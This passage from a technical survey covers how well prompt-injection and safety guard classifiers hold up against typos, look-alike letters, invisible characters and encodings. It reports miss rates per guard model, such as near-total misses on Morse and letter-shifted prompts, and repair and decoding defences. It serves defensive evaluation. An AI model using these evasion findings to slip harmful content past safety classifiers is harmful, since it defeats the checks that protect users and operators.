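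Their test combines 16 public datasets with 12,111 texts. For every dataset, they use the same threshold, the one with the highest F1 that keeps the overall false alarm rate at or below 1%. F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of harmful texts caught, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. At this threshold, the detector caught 95.4% of the attacks and had an F1 of 97.4%. Choosing the threshold by F1 alone would have raised F1 to 98.7% and the detection rate to 98.9%, but the false alarm rate would have been 4.2%.

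On a dataset called BIPIA, retuning the threshold raised the detector's F1 from 80.2% at the common threshold to 91.9%. Goehausen and Sousa retuned it to match a competitor's false alarm rate on that dataset. They warn that such figures are slightly too high, because they chose the threshold on the same texts they then scored. Where they compare the detector with the best competitor on each dataset, they add a retuned result only if retuning improved the detector's score. The paper's two accounts of how the common threshold was chosen also conflict. One passage describes a search over the predictions later used for scoring, and another describes a choice made on separate data. If the first is correct, the main result is somewhat too high as well.

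Independent work supports fixing the alarm threshold before testing. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) acknowledges that setting the threshold to give a 1% false alarm rate on the evaluated texts favours the detectors, since a real deployment must choose it in advance. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set a threshold for each of three detectors so that about 1% of the harmless prompts in one collection would raise an alarm, then left it unchanged. Across the other test sets, miss rates ranged from 1% to 97%. Retuning the thresholds for each set might have hidden some of these differences.

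The procedure for choosing a threshold can be unstable. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a detector five times with different random starting points and chose each threshold on separate validation data. The thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. They fixed these thresholds before running frozen test sets that included look-alike letters and digits in place of letters. They then tried every threshold, and none gave any of the detectors they trained both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false alarm rate of 10% or less on harmless prompts about security. A different threshold would therefore not have fixed the poor results.

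A general language model that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" has no threshold to adjust, and the wording of its instructions determines the operating point. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B four sets of instructions for finding attacks hidden in documents. The model caught 11% of the attacks with a 1.4% false alarm rate under one set, and 93% with an 18.9% false alarm rate under another.

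### Testing on a dataset left out of training

Some studies avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value of 1 means that every harmful text scores higher than every harmless one.

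A classifier can have a high AUC and still perform poorly at a strict threshold. Suppose 20 of 1,000 harmless texts score higher than every harmful text, and the other 980 score lower than all of them. The AUC is 0.98, but any threshold with a false alarm rate below 2% misses every harmful text. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) found that the models with the best ranking scores were not always the best when few false alarms were allowed.

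The AUC can also be too high because of how developers split their data. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. He trained simple classifiers on a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. In the usual test, five-fold cross-validation, a program shuffles all the prompts into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. Prompts from every dataset then appear on both sides. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the classifier trains on all datasets but one and is tested on the one left out:

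score for dataset i = metric(classifier trained on all datasets except i, dataset i)

Fomin merged two closely related datasets for this test, leaving 17 datasets. The table gives the AUC for classifiers built on four language models, along with the gaps Fomin reports. The reported gap in the last row does not match the two AUC values there, which differ by 16.9 points.

| Language model | Cross-validation | Leave-one-dataset-out | Gap in points |
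|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

One likely reason is that a classifier can learn to recognise the dataset instead of the harm. Six of the 17 datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so the label of any prompt in these 11 can be predicted from its source. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset with up to 96.6% accuracy. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a 12.5-point accuracy gap remained on five datasets that contained both kinds of prompt. When Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, the AUC hardly changed, and he doesn't claim that these features caused the gap.

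The average also hides large differences between datasets. On Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell by 1.2 points for one dataset and by 25.4 for another, though the two tests used different samples from each dataset. Part of the drop in the overall AUC may come from combining scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, which may not use the same scale. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), which uses the same kind of test, warns that such mismatches make absolute values less reliable than differences between methods. Constellation Network's *Gate AI on the Public Prompt-Injection Leaderboard* (2026) reports a much smaller drop, with F1 falling from 97.4% to 94.6%, although the company retrained only the detector's final stage.

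Training on altered text creates a further risk that the classifier will recognise a seed in the test because another variant of that seed was in the training data. To check for this, Goehausen and Sousa grouped texts that share about 80% or more of their five-character sequences and kept each group on one side of the train-test split. They note that this doesn't catch heavy paraphrases or encoded copies. In a mutation test, evaluators know which seed each variant came from, so they can keep all of a seed's variants together.

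Leave-one-dataset-out testing requires training a new classifier for each dataset. This takes minutes per dataset for classifiers as simple as Fomin's, but could take too much compute to be practical for a guard model. Evaluators who have only the finished model can't retrain it without the held-out dataset, but they can write new seeds after the model's release, and these seeds cannot have been in its training data.

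## Character changes: typos, camouflaged words and look-alike letters

The effect of a typo, camouflaged word or look-alike letter on a classifier depends partly on its tokenizer, which may turn one altered letter into several unfamiliar tokens.

### The word "prize" in a tokenizer

Most language models use tokenizers that learn their vocabulary from a large collection of text. A widely used method called byte-pair encoding (BPE) starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often, and adds the merged pair to the vocabulary. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size. To tokenize a word, the finished tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the same merges in the order it learned them.

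Suppose a tiny tokenizer has learned four merges: i + z, iz + e, p + r, and pr + ize. It turns "prize" into "p r iz e", then "p r ize", then "pr ize", and finally a single token. Real tokenizers have many thousands of merges but work the same way. The table shows how the tiny tokenizer splits four altered versions of the word. The last column shows the result for a byte-level tokenizer, which learns no merges and treats every byte (the unit in which computers store text) as a token.

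| Text | Change | Tokens after merging | Byte-level tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| prize | None | prize | 5 letters |
| przie | Two letters swapped | pr, z, i, e | The same 5 letters, two of them swapped |
| p r i z e | Spaces inserted | p, r, i, z, e | 5 letters and 4 spaces |
| pr1ze | Digit for a letter | pr, 1, z, e | 4 letters and a digit |
| prizе | Cyrillic "е" for Latin "e" | pr, iz, and two bytes | 4 letters and two bytes |

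The spaces prevent every merge because most tokenizers first split text at its spaces and never merge across a split. The Cyrillic letter becomes two bytes because many tokenizers keep all 256 bytes in their vocabulary as a fallback for characters without their own token. A tokenizer without this fallback would replace the letter with an "unknown" token.

As with "umbrlela", fragments such as "pr, z, i, e" seldom occur together in training. Common typos may avoid this problem. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) note in *TokSuite* that a tokenizer trained on web pages is more likely to have a single token for "teh" than one trained on carefully edited text.

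Tokenizers also differ in how they choose their units. RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT) and Llama 2 use BPE, according to *Tokenization Matters! Degrading Large Language Models through Challenging Their Tokenization* (2024). BERT uses WordPiece, which merges the most strongly associated pairs rather than the most frequent ones. ALBERT uses Unigram, which starts with a large vocabulary and trims it.

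It is hard to tell how much these choices matter by comparing existing models, because the models also differ in size and training data. Altıntaş and colleagues therefore trained 14 language models of about a billion parameters each, with the same architecture and starting values and the same mix of training text, but 14 different tokenizers. They gave the models easy questions, such as the capital of France, and then altered versions of the same questions. They measured the relative drop in accuracy:

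(accuracy on original questions − accuracy on altered questions) / accuracy on original questions

For English questions with typos, spacing errors, look-alike letters and scanning errors, the drop averaged 15%. It ranged from 10% with the TokenMonster tokenizer to 19% with the tokenizer from Aya, a multilingual model. The byte-level tokenizer from the model ByT5 was near the average at 14%. It did best on English spelling and grammar mistakes, with a drop of 4% against an average of 11%, but it produces far more tokens per word, which makes the model slower to run. In the other four languages, the drop from typos and similar noise averaged 21%.

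Larger models were only slightly more robust. With the Llama 3.2 tokenizer, the average drop across all types of alteration was 26% for models with 300 million and one billion parameters, and 22% for a model with seven billion. These were general models answering quiz questions, so the percentages don't predict a classifier's miss rate. But the results suggest that no current tokenizer makes character changes harmless, and that classifier developers can't rely on larger models to solve the problem.

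### Miss rates for typos and camouflage

Bassani and Sanchez published their results in November 2025 and tested models available by February of that year. The table gives miss rates as percentages of the 100 unsafe prompts. The "single" columns show the lowest and highest miss rates among the five kinds of typo and the six kinds of camouflage.

| Model | Unaltered | Typos, single | Typos, best-of-set | Camouflage, single | Camouflage, best-of-set |
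|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (four models) | 0–1 | 0–4 | 0–5 | 0–4 | 0–7 |
| Llama Guard | 14 | 16–34 | 48 | 19–46 | 64 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 8 | 17–33 | 50 | 14–48 | 65 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 3 | 11–23 | 44 | 7–26 | 50 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1 | 6–13 | 20 | 2–22 | 32 |
| Llama Guard Defensive | 0 | 1–16 | 24 | 2–17 | 30 |
| Llama Guard Permissive | 6 | 10–24 | 39 | 5–38 | 51 |
| MD-Judge | 3 | 15–34 | 47 | 20–50 | 64 |
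| Mistral 7B | 13 | 16–29 | 50 | 16–37 | 69 |
| Mistral 7B with MD-Judge's instructions | 2 | 7–22 | 36 | 6–40 | 57 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 26 | 33–42 | 56 | 28–49 | 64 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 28 | 34–43 | 48 | 27–55 | 64 |

For Llama Guard 3 8B, the paper's results table gives a best-of-set miss rate of 32% for camouflage, but its text gives 30%, which is the table's figure for Llama Guard Defensive. This report uses the 32% figure.

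The Granite Guardian models missed very few altered prompts, but they also flagged many harmless prompts with the same alterations, so their low miss rates don't show that they recognised the words. Among the other models, some that missed few unaltered prompts still missed many altered ones. MD-Judge missed only 3% of the unaltered prompts, but it missed at least one camouflaged version of 64% of them. The corresponding figures for ShieldGemma 9B were 28% and 64%.

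The share of prompts missed varied widely with the kind of alteration. On average, the 11 models outside the Granite family missed 9% of the unaltered prompts. Inserting one letter per keyword raised this to 15%, deleting one raised it to 23%, and replacing one or swapping two raised it to 26%. For camouflage, the averages were 17% for split words, 18% for look-alike characters, 21% for full stops between letters, 22% for spaces between letters, 29% for swapped syllables and 38% for missing vowels.

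The models missed fewer prompts when an alteration kept all the letters in order. Llama Guard 3 8B missed only 3% of prompts with spaced-out keywords but 22% of those without vowels. A model can reconstruct "p r i z e" from its letters, but it has to infer the ones missing from "prz". Fragmentation therefore explains only part of the misses. If the number of fragments determined the result, spaces and full stops between letters should have caused the most misses, because they reduce a word to single letters. Some of the other misses may not be real failures, because vowelless words are harder for people to read too, and Bassani and Sanchez don't describe checking whether readers could understand them.

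Models differ in how well they recognize words whose letters have been separated. Llama Guard 3 1B missed 26% of the prompts with spaces between the letters of keywords, while its larger version missed 3%. The larger ShieldGemma model did no better than the smaller one, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

### A newer kind of classifier

Few comparable figures exist for guard models released since the JRC study, but one experiment tested a newer and cheaper kind of classifier, the activation probe. This is a simple classifier like Fomin's that works with the activations of the chatbot's own model, so the operator doesn't have to run a separate guard model. Many probes use only the activations at the last token of the message. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) trained such a probe on Llama 3.1 8B with prompts from 29 public datasets.

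They then added an average of 3.3 small slips to each message, mostly near the end. The slips included hitting a neighbouring key in the last word, typing a full stop instead of a question mark, and capitalising a letter by mistake. At a 1% false alarm rate, the detection rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. David and colleagues cite an estimate that over 40% of real messages to language models contain typing or grammatical errors, so this kind of loss would occur in ordinary use as well as when people deliberately disguise their messages.

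A model's activations at each token are numbers that can be pictured as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. A typo turned the arrow at the misspelled token by 43 to 56 degrees on average. These typos didn't change the number of tokens in the word, so an unfamiliar token can have a large effect even when the word isn't split into more pieces. The effect fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens.

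A probe that uses only the last token is therefore vulnerable mainly to typos just before it. When David and colleagues added a short fixed text after the user's message and placed the probe there, detection fell by 0.6 points instead of 12. Averaging over the last 16 tokens also worked well for typos near the end, with a loss of 0.9 points, but the loss rose to 4.5 points when every second word contained a typo.

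Unfamiliar kinds of prompt may be a bigger problem for these probes than typos. Even without typos, the AUC of the study's five designs fell from about 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92 on datasets left out of training.

### How misses grow with the amount of change

The JRC study altered every keyword, so it doesn't show how many changes it takes to cause a miss. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (October 2026), Creanga and Dinu tested this on a related kind of program, a RoBERTa classifier that labels text as written by a person or by a machine. They replaced a growing share of the letters in machine-written texts with look-alikes from other alphabets and counted how many texts the classifier labelled human.

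| Letters replaced | Average number per text | Texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 5% | 15 | 13% |
| 10% | 30 | 32% |
| 15% | 45 | 40% |
| 20% | 60 | 41% |
| 30% | 89 | 41% |

Most of the drop in detection occurred between 5% and 15% replacement, and replacing more than 20% made no further difference. Creanga and Dinu attribute the misses to the tokenizer, which turns common tokens into rare or unknown ones. They don't explain the plateau, but the classifier may label most unusual text as machine-written anyway. At its default threshold, it also gave that label to 76.3% of human-written scientific abstracts. This tendency may account for some of the 59% that it still caught.

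A threshold of 0.9999 removed the false alarms on the abstracts, but the classifier then caught only 1.2% of unaltered machine-written text and missed 97% of the texts with look-alike letters. At the default threshold, the miss rate in this comparison was 30%, but the share of letters replaced is not given.

Another detector of machine-written text hardly reacts to look-alikes at all. La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Luminol-AIDetect*, start from perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens it is

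perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(token | preceding tokens))

so a text whose every token was easy to predict has a low perplexity. Luminol-AIDetect computes this value twice with a small language model, GPT-Neo. In between, it shuffles the sentences within each paragraph, or the words if the text is only one sentence long. La Cava and Tagarelli expect shuffling to disrupt machine-written text more than human text, because language models write with a more regular flow from sentence to sentence.

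The program then calculates five features from the two perplexities: their sum, difference, ratio, log ratio and percentage change. For each type of text, such as news or recipes, the researchers had already fitted curves showing how common each value is in human-written and machine-written examples. For each feature, the program picks the group in which the value is more common, then assigns the text to the group picked most often.

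Luminol-AIDetect missed 0.6% of texts with look-alike letters, while two well-known detectors, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, each missed 97.9%. Luminol-AIDetect missed 0.2% of texts with invisible characters and 2.8% of those with misspellings, where Binoculars did better at 0.7%. Luminol-AIDetect and Fast-DetectGPT both used GPT-Neo in this comparison, so the tokenizer can't explain the large gap between them on look-alike letters, and how a detector uses the tokens can matter as much as how the tokenizer splits the text.

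However, the miss rate may be low because the detector reacts to the look-alikes themselves. Luminol-AIDetect missed 3.1% of the unaltered texts, so look-alikes made machine-written text easier to catch. They probably raise both perplexities, and the features tend to be larger for machine-written text even without them. A human text containing the same look-alikes might therefore also be flagged. La Cava and Tagarelli altered only the machine-written texts, so their test can't show whether this happens.

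These detectors look for statistical traces spread over a whole text, whereas a text may be harmful because of a few words, and changing a handful of letters could be enough to hide those. The percentages therefore can't be applied to safety classifiers. The RoBERTa test is still a good reason to measure miss rates at several levels of change, since a single test at 20% would not have shown the steep rise before it.

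### Repairing characters before classification

Operators can undo many character changes before the classifier receives the text. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, provides some of the tools. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2020) defines two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent sequences represent the same character and should look the same. A computer can store "é", for instance, as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent. Compatibility equivalence is looser and covers characters that differ in style or layout. In examples from an earlier edition (2018), "i₉" becomes "i9" and "¼" becomes "1/4".

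Unicode has four normalisation forms. NFC and NFD unify only canonically equivalent characters, while NFKC and NFKD also unify compatible ones. The forms ending in C combine letters and accents into single characters where possible, and those ending in D separate them. NFKC is the most useful form for a classifier because it turns decorative letters, such as the wide "ｐｒｉｚｅ", into ordinary ones. In the tokenizer experiment, decorative Unicode characters reduced accuracy by 53% on average, but XGLM, the model whose tokenizer applies NFKC, lost only 11%.

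NFKC normalisation loses information. It turns "5²" into "52", and Altıntaş and colleagues point out that XGLM's tokenizer can't reproduce decorative characters. The Unicode Consortium therefore recommends NFC for general text and considers NFKC most appropriate for restricted uses, such as user names and other identifiers. An operator can avoid part of the problem by normalising a copy for the classifier and passing the original on to the recipient.

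NFKC doesn't change Cyrillic or Greek letters into Latin ones, because a Cyrillic "е" and a Latin "e" are different letters even though they look alike. When Creanga and Dinu applied NFKC to texts with 20% look-alikes, their classifier missed 41% of the texts, the same share as without NFKC.

Invisible characters also survive. A zero-width space between the "i" and the "z" of "prize" doesn't change how the word looks, but it prevents the tokenizer from merging the letters. A program can delete such characters by checking each character against a list, which does little damage in English. But Persian and several Indian scripts use two invisible characters, the zero-width joiner and non-joiner, to control how neighbouring letters connect, and deleting them can misspell a word. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2023) has a section on the limited contexts in which identifiers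 may contain these two characters. A careful program would similarly delete them between Latin letters but keep them in scripts that need them.

For look-alikes, the Unicode Consortium publishes a file called confusables.txt, which maps about 6,565 characters to others they resemble. The file is intended for comparing text. As the developer paultendo explains in *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*, a program converts two names into a common form, called a skeleton, and treats them as confusable if the skeletons match. A website can use this to stop people from registering names that look like existing ones.

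Skeletons are not meant to be read, and applying the whole table to ordinary text would damage it. For example, the table maps "m" to "rn" because they look alike, so "meeting" would become "rneeting". The table also disagrees with NFKC on 31 characters, according to paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. NFKC turns the old long s (ſ) into "s", while the table maps it to "f", so the result depends on which is applied first. Developers of classifiers are better off with a shorter table limited to letters from other alphabets.

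Creanga and Dinu used such a table for common look-alikes, and the miss rate fell from 41% to 2%. An operator would probably see a smaller improvement, because the test used known substitutions and a table can only reverse the ones it contains.

Even a short table that converts look-alike Cyrillic letters to Latin ones harms people who write in Cyrillic. It would turn the Russian word "рост" (growth) into a mixture of Latin and Cyrillic letters, so a multilingual classifier would receive fragments instead of a familiar word. To avoid this, a program can convert letters only in words that mix alphabets, which leaves ordinary Russian unchanged. This rule misses English words disguised entirely in Cyrillic letters, which the Unicode Consortium calls whole-script confusables. A program would have to use the surrounding words to decide whether such a word is ordinary Russian or disguised English.

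### Repairing spacing, digits and spelling

Unicode's tools don't repair "p r i z e" or "pr1ze" because they contain only ordinary characters, so developers have to write extra rules. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) did this in *Baszta* for a small Polish safety classifier with five categories of harm. Their program converts Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes, rejoins spaced-out words, shortens runs of repeated letters and turns digits back into letters. It leaves web addresses, email addresses and numbers alone.

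They tested it on 520 harmful Polish prompts. The table shows how often a category label differed from the one for the unaltered prompt.

| Alteration | Labels changed without repair | Labels changed with repair |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Digits for letters | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Inserted spaces | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Accents removed | 2.6% | 2.6% |
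| Heavy combination | 12.4% | 7.8% |

On average, the share of changed labels fell from 8.7% to 3.0%. The F1 score, averaged over the five categories, was 49.6 on unaltered prompts. The alterations reduced it to 40.5, and the repair raised it to 47.3. The heavy combination was the hardest to undo, probably because one alteration can stop the repair rule for another from working.

Górski and colleagues acknowledge that their test is partly circular, since the program reverses alterations they made themselves. They had also trained the classifier on three of the six kinds of alteration, which may have limited the damage when the text wasn't repaired. All 520 prompts were harmful, so the test can't show whether the repairs cause false alarms.

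By design, the program doesn't restore missing accents. In Polish, "sad" means orchard and "sąd" means court, and a rule can't determine which of them somebody meant by "sad". The classifier also handled missing accents well, so restoring them would have helped little.

Ordinary typos need a spelling corrector, which looks for dictionary words that differ from the typed word by one or two letters and picks the most likely. Several words may be equally close. On a US keyboard, the "x" in "prixe" is next to "z", "c" and "d", so the writer could have meant "prize", "price" or "pride". A corrector that considers the neighbouring words would choose "prize" in "she won first prixe" and "price" in "the prixe of milk".

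Bassani and Sanchez suggest that cleaning up the input could reduce the misses caused by typos, but they didn't test it. Lee and Ng's spam program shows that such repairs can work, though spam used a fairly limited vocabulary. Prompts to a chatbot also contain names, slang, program code and words from many languages, and a corrector may change these even when they are correct. For example, it might change the Spanish word "dinero" (money) to "diner", which is one letter away. If a correction happens to produce a word associated with harm, the classifier may flag a harmless message. This would happen most often to people whose names or dialects are missing from the dictionary.

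## Encodings and ciphers

A misspelled or camouflaged word leaves a classifier something to work with, because the rest of the sentence is unchanged and the word usually keeps most of its letters. An encoding replaces every character. Base64, which email programs use to send attachments as plain text, turns "The meeting starts at noon" into:

VGhlIG1lZXRpbmcgc3RhcnRzIGF0IG5vb24=

A Base64 encoder takes the text three bytes at a time, divides their 24 bits into four groups of six, and writes each group as one of 64 characters, so the original words and spaces are no longer visible. Adding encoded words to a word list wouldn't help much, because a word's encoding depends on where it falls in the three-byte groups. On its own, "noon" becomes "bm9vbg==", which doesn't appear in the line above.

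To catch harmful encoded text, a classifier has to decode it, receive a copy that another program has decoded, or reject the message because of its format. Few people can read Base64, so missing a harmful Base64 message matters mainly when the recipient is a chatbot.

### Miss rates for three formats

Bassani and Sanchez tested a 13-place letter shift, Morse code and decimal character codes, in which "noon" becomes "110 111 111 110". The table gives the miss rates as percentages of the 100 unsafe prompts.

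| Model | Letter shift | Morse code | Character codes | Best-of-set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 43 | 0 | 0 | 43 |
| Granite Guardian 3 8B | 4 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 62 | 100 | 4 | 100 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 21 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Llama Guard | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 86 | 30 | 0 | 89 |
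| Llama Guard 3 8B | 74 | 100 | 71 | 100 |
| Llama Guard Defensive | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Llama Guard Permissive | 91 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| MD-Judge | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 100 | 100 | 53 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B with MD-Judge's instructions | 100 | 100 | 52 | 100 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Twelve of the 15 models missed every prompt in at least one format, and four missed every prompt in all three. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 74% of the letter-shifted prompts, 71% of those in character codes and all of those in Morse code, compared with at most 22% for any one kind of camouflage. Most of the low miss rates in the table come from models that also flagged harmless prompts in the same format.

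### Lack of training or lack of ability

Bassani and Sanchez attribute the misses to training data. Developers fine-tuned most guard models on collections derived from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of rated chatbot conversations, which probably contains no ciphers. They argue that the original training data of the underlying general models probably included all three formats.

Fine-tuning alone doesn't seem to explain these failures. Mistral 7B, the general model from which MD-Judge was fine-tuned, also missed every letter-shifted and Morse prompt. It flagged 47 of the 100 unsafe prompts in character codes, but also 43 of the 100 safe ones, so it probably wasn't decoding them.

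Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, gave two general models text in 19 formats and asked them to write out the original. Llama 3.1 8B, on which Llama Guard 3 8B is based, never recovered the original in 12 formats. A version of Mistral 7B, used as a stand-in for the base of the guard model WildGuard, never did so in 14. The two guard models flagged at most 2 of 100 harmful prompts in any of the 12 byte and character ciphers, which included Base64, Morse code and several letter shifts. Both guard models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

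Fine-tuning affects the verdict on text that a model can't decode. Nvidia fine-tuned two versions of Llama Guard, called Defensive and Permissive. Defensive flagged every unsafe prompt in Morse code, while Permissive flagged one. Defensive also flagged every safe prompt in Morse code, so it had a different default verdict but was no better at decoding the text.

The letter shift is a partial exception. Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 26 of the unsafe prompts in this format and only 3 of the safe ones, and its smaller version flagged 14 unsafe prompts and no safe ones. These results suggest that some models recover a little of the meaning, although Bassani and Sanchez conclude that guard models can't understand enciphered requests. The ability doesn't seem dependable, since Llama Guard 3 8B flagged only 2 of 100 prompts with the same letter shift in the test by Zhang and colleagues. That test used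 different prompts and put a sentence naming the encoding before each one, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

Lack of training is therefore a reasonable explanation only if "training" includes learning to decode. Training a guard model on more enciphered prompts labelled "harmful" could change its default verdict without teaching it to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

### Decoding before classification

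An operator can avoid the problem by having a small program decode the text first. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DecipherGuard*, built such a program for Llama Guard 3 8B. It tries to decode the message as Base64. If that fails, it uses a language detector to check for Zulu, which it translates into English. Otherwise, it tries each letter shift in turn until the detector recognises English.

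One test of a decoding program used harmful prompts altered in ten ways, three of which the program was designed to undo. The other seven mostly added a fictional frame, instructions or program code. Decoding alone raised the detection rate across all ten from 57.7% to 76.2%. If decoding made no difference to the other seven, the gain on those three averaged about 62 percentage points.

The results for individual formats are higher, but they combine decoding with fine-tuning. Detection rose from 2.6% to 98.7% for Base64 and from 4.8% to 84.9% for the letter shift. With fine-tuning but no decoding, overall detection was 92.3%, so the model must have flagged at least 74% of the encoded and translated prompts without a decoder. Yang and colleagues had fine-tuned it on altered prompts that were all harmful, so it may have learned to flag the formats themselves. They didn't encode any of the 2,000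 harmless prompts in their test, so the results can't show whether it did. On those unencoded prompts, their combined score implies a false alarm rate of about 0.1% with or without decoding, and 1.1% when fine-tuning was added.

#### Recognising the format

The program has to decide which parts of a message to decode. In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) describe a small classifier that detected every Base64 prompt in their test after a preprocessing step had decoded it. They report that without decoding, these prompts look much like harmless ones to the classifier. But the paper's rule for finding Base64 matches any four consecutive characters from the Base64 alphabet, which includes all the ordinary letters. The rule therefore matches the word "noon", which decodes to three bytes that don't form readable text. A decoder needs to check its output and discard such results.

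Letter shifts are harder to recognise because any shift of a text is another string of letters. The algorithm printed in *DecipherGuard* would also apply every shift to a message in French. If the detector misidentified one of the results as English, the classifier would receive gibberish instead of a readable message. An operator can reduce this risk by classifying both the original and the decoded copy and flagging the message if either is harmful, but this requires a second classification.

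#### Nested encodings and the cost of decoding

Someone can also encode a text twice. Encoding "noon" in Base64 gives "bm9vbg==", and encoding the result gives "Ym05dmJnPT0=". The program by Yang and colleagues decodes the text only once, so the classifier would receive "bm9vbg==".

A program can instead repeat the process until nothing more decodes. With Base64 alone this is cheap. Each pass shortens the text by about a quarter, so all the passes together process at most about four times the original length:

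1 + 3/4 + (3/4)² + … = 4

Decoding work grows much faster when the format is ambiguous. If the program keeps *k* possible readings at every level, it has *k*ᵈ candidates after *d* levels. Five readings and three levels give 125 candidates, and the classifier may have to check all of them. Operators therefore need to limit both the depth and the total amount of decoded text. They also have to decide what to do with a message that reaches a limit, since letting it through would leave a way around the classifier and blocking it could stop legitimate files.

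Yang and colleagues timed a single pass. Their fine-tuned guard model took 333 milliseconds per prompt. Checking for Base64 added 0.2 milliseconds and checking for Zulu added 0.5, but trying the letter shifts added 37 because the language detector has to examine each result. The decoding step made classification about 11% slower.

#### Rejecting the format

Operators who don't want to decode messages can block anything that looks encoded. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, propose a test that works without identifying the encoding. Encoded text, like a misspelled word, breaks into many short tokens. In one example, an English passage of 613 characters took 128 tokens, and the same passage with shifted letters took 294, so the average fell from 4.8 characters per token to 2.1.

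Researchers encoded about 20,000 English prompts in five ways, including Base64, a letter shift and reversed text. For each of four tokenizers, they chose one threshold for all five encodings, between 2.69 and 2.92 characters per token, and labelled every prompt below it as encoded. The labels were right at least 99% of the time for every encoding. The measured accuracy is probably slightly too high because they chose the thresholds on the same prompts. The test works on passages as short as about three tokens, so a program can also move a small window through a message to find an encoded part in otherwise normal text.

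Ordinary Chinese and Arabic text also has few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore use a second tokenizer to identify such scripts first, but they don't cover enciphered text in those scripts. Program code, long web addresses and tables of numbers may also be mistaken for enciphered text, since they contain strings that are rare in ordinary prose.

A string that passes a format test may still be harmless, because people have many ordinary reasons to paste encoded data into a chatbot. Web pages can contain small images in Base64, configuration files contain keys and certificates, and a programmer may want help with a file that won't decode. How much blocking these messages would disrupt users depends on the chatbot's purpose. Yang and colleagues worked with Transurban, a toll-road operator whose customers presumably have little need to send Base64 to its inquiry chatbot. A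 coding assistant that rejected every encoded string would interrupt legitimate work. It could instead decode the strings and classify those that contain text, but a text classifier can't assess a decoded image.

### Using a more capable model

A large general model may be able to decode the message and judge it in one step, which would also cover formats that nobody has written a decoder for. But a larger guard model isn't necessarily enough, since ShieldGemma 9B and 2B both missed every enciphered prompt.

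General models also fail to decode some ciphers. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on harmless enciphered text. They could decode only ciphers that were common in their training data. All three struggled with Bacon's cipher, which is simple but rare and multiplied the number of tokens by almost eight. Current models can probably decode more formats. An ordinary program is still better for a known format such as Base64, because it decodes exactly and takes a fraction of a millisecond.

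Even a capable classifier may be weaker than the chatbot it protects. Zhang and colleagues cite a mathematical result that no filter much faster than the model it protects can separate harmful from harmless prompts in every case. An activation probe narrows the gap in ability because it uses the chatbot's own processing of the message. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), a probe's AUC on enciphered text rose to about 0.99 after the underlying model learned to decode the ciphers.

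### Whether the evidence is lost or overridden

A classifier may fail to recognise the harmful content in an altered text, or it may recognise the content at an early stage of processing and still return "harmless". Developers would have to fix the first failure by training the model on the altered form, and the second by correcting how it labels content it already recognises.

*Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) studies a classifier of scripts written in PowerShell, Microsoft's language for automating tasks. Administrators and writers of malicious software use many of the same PowerShell commands. The paper compares Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a model trained further on cybersecurity texts, with the general model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

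He altered only malicious scripts that the classifier had caught in their original form. A harmless example is replacing the command "Get-ChildItem", which lists the files in a folder, with its standard short form "gci". A parser or a manual check confirmed that each variant was valid PowerShell, and further checks that details such as web addresses and file names were unchanged. The variants came in three tiers.

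| Tier | What changes | Variants | Missed by Foundation-Sec | Missed by Llama 3.1 |
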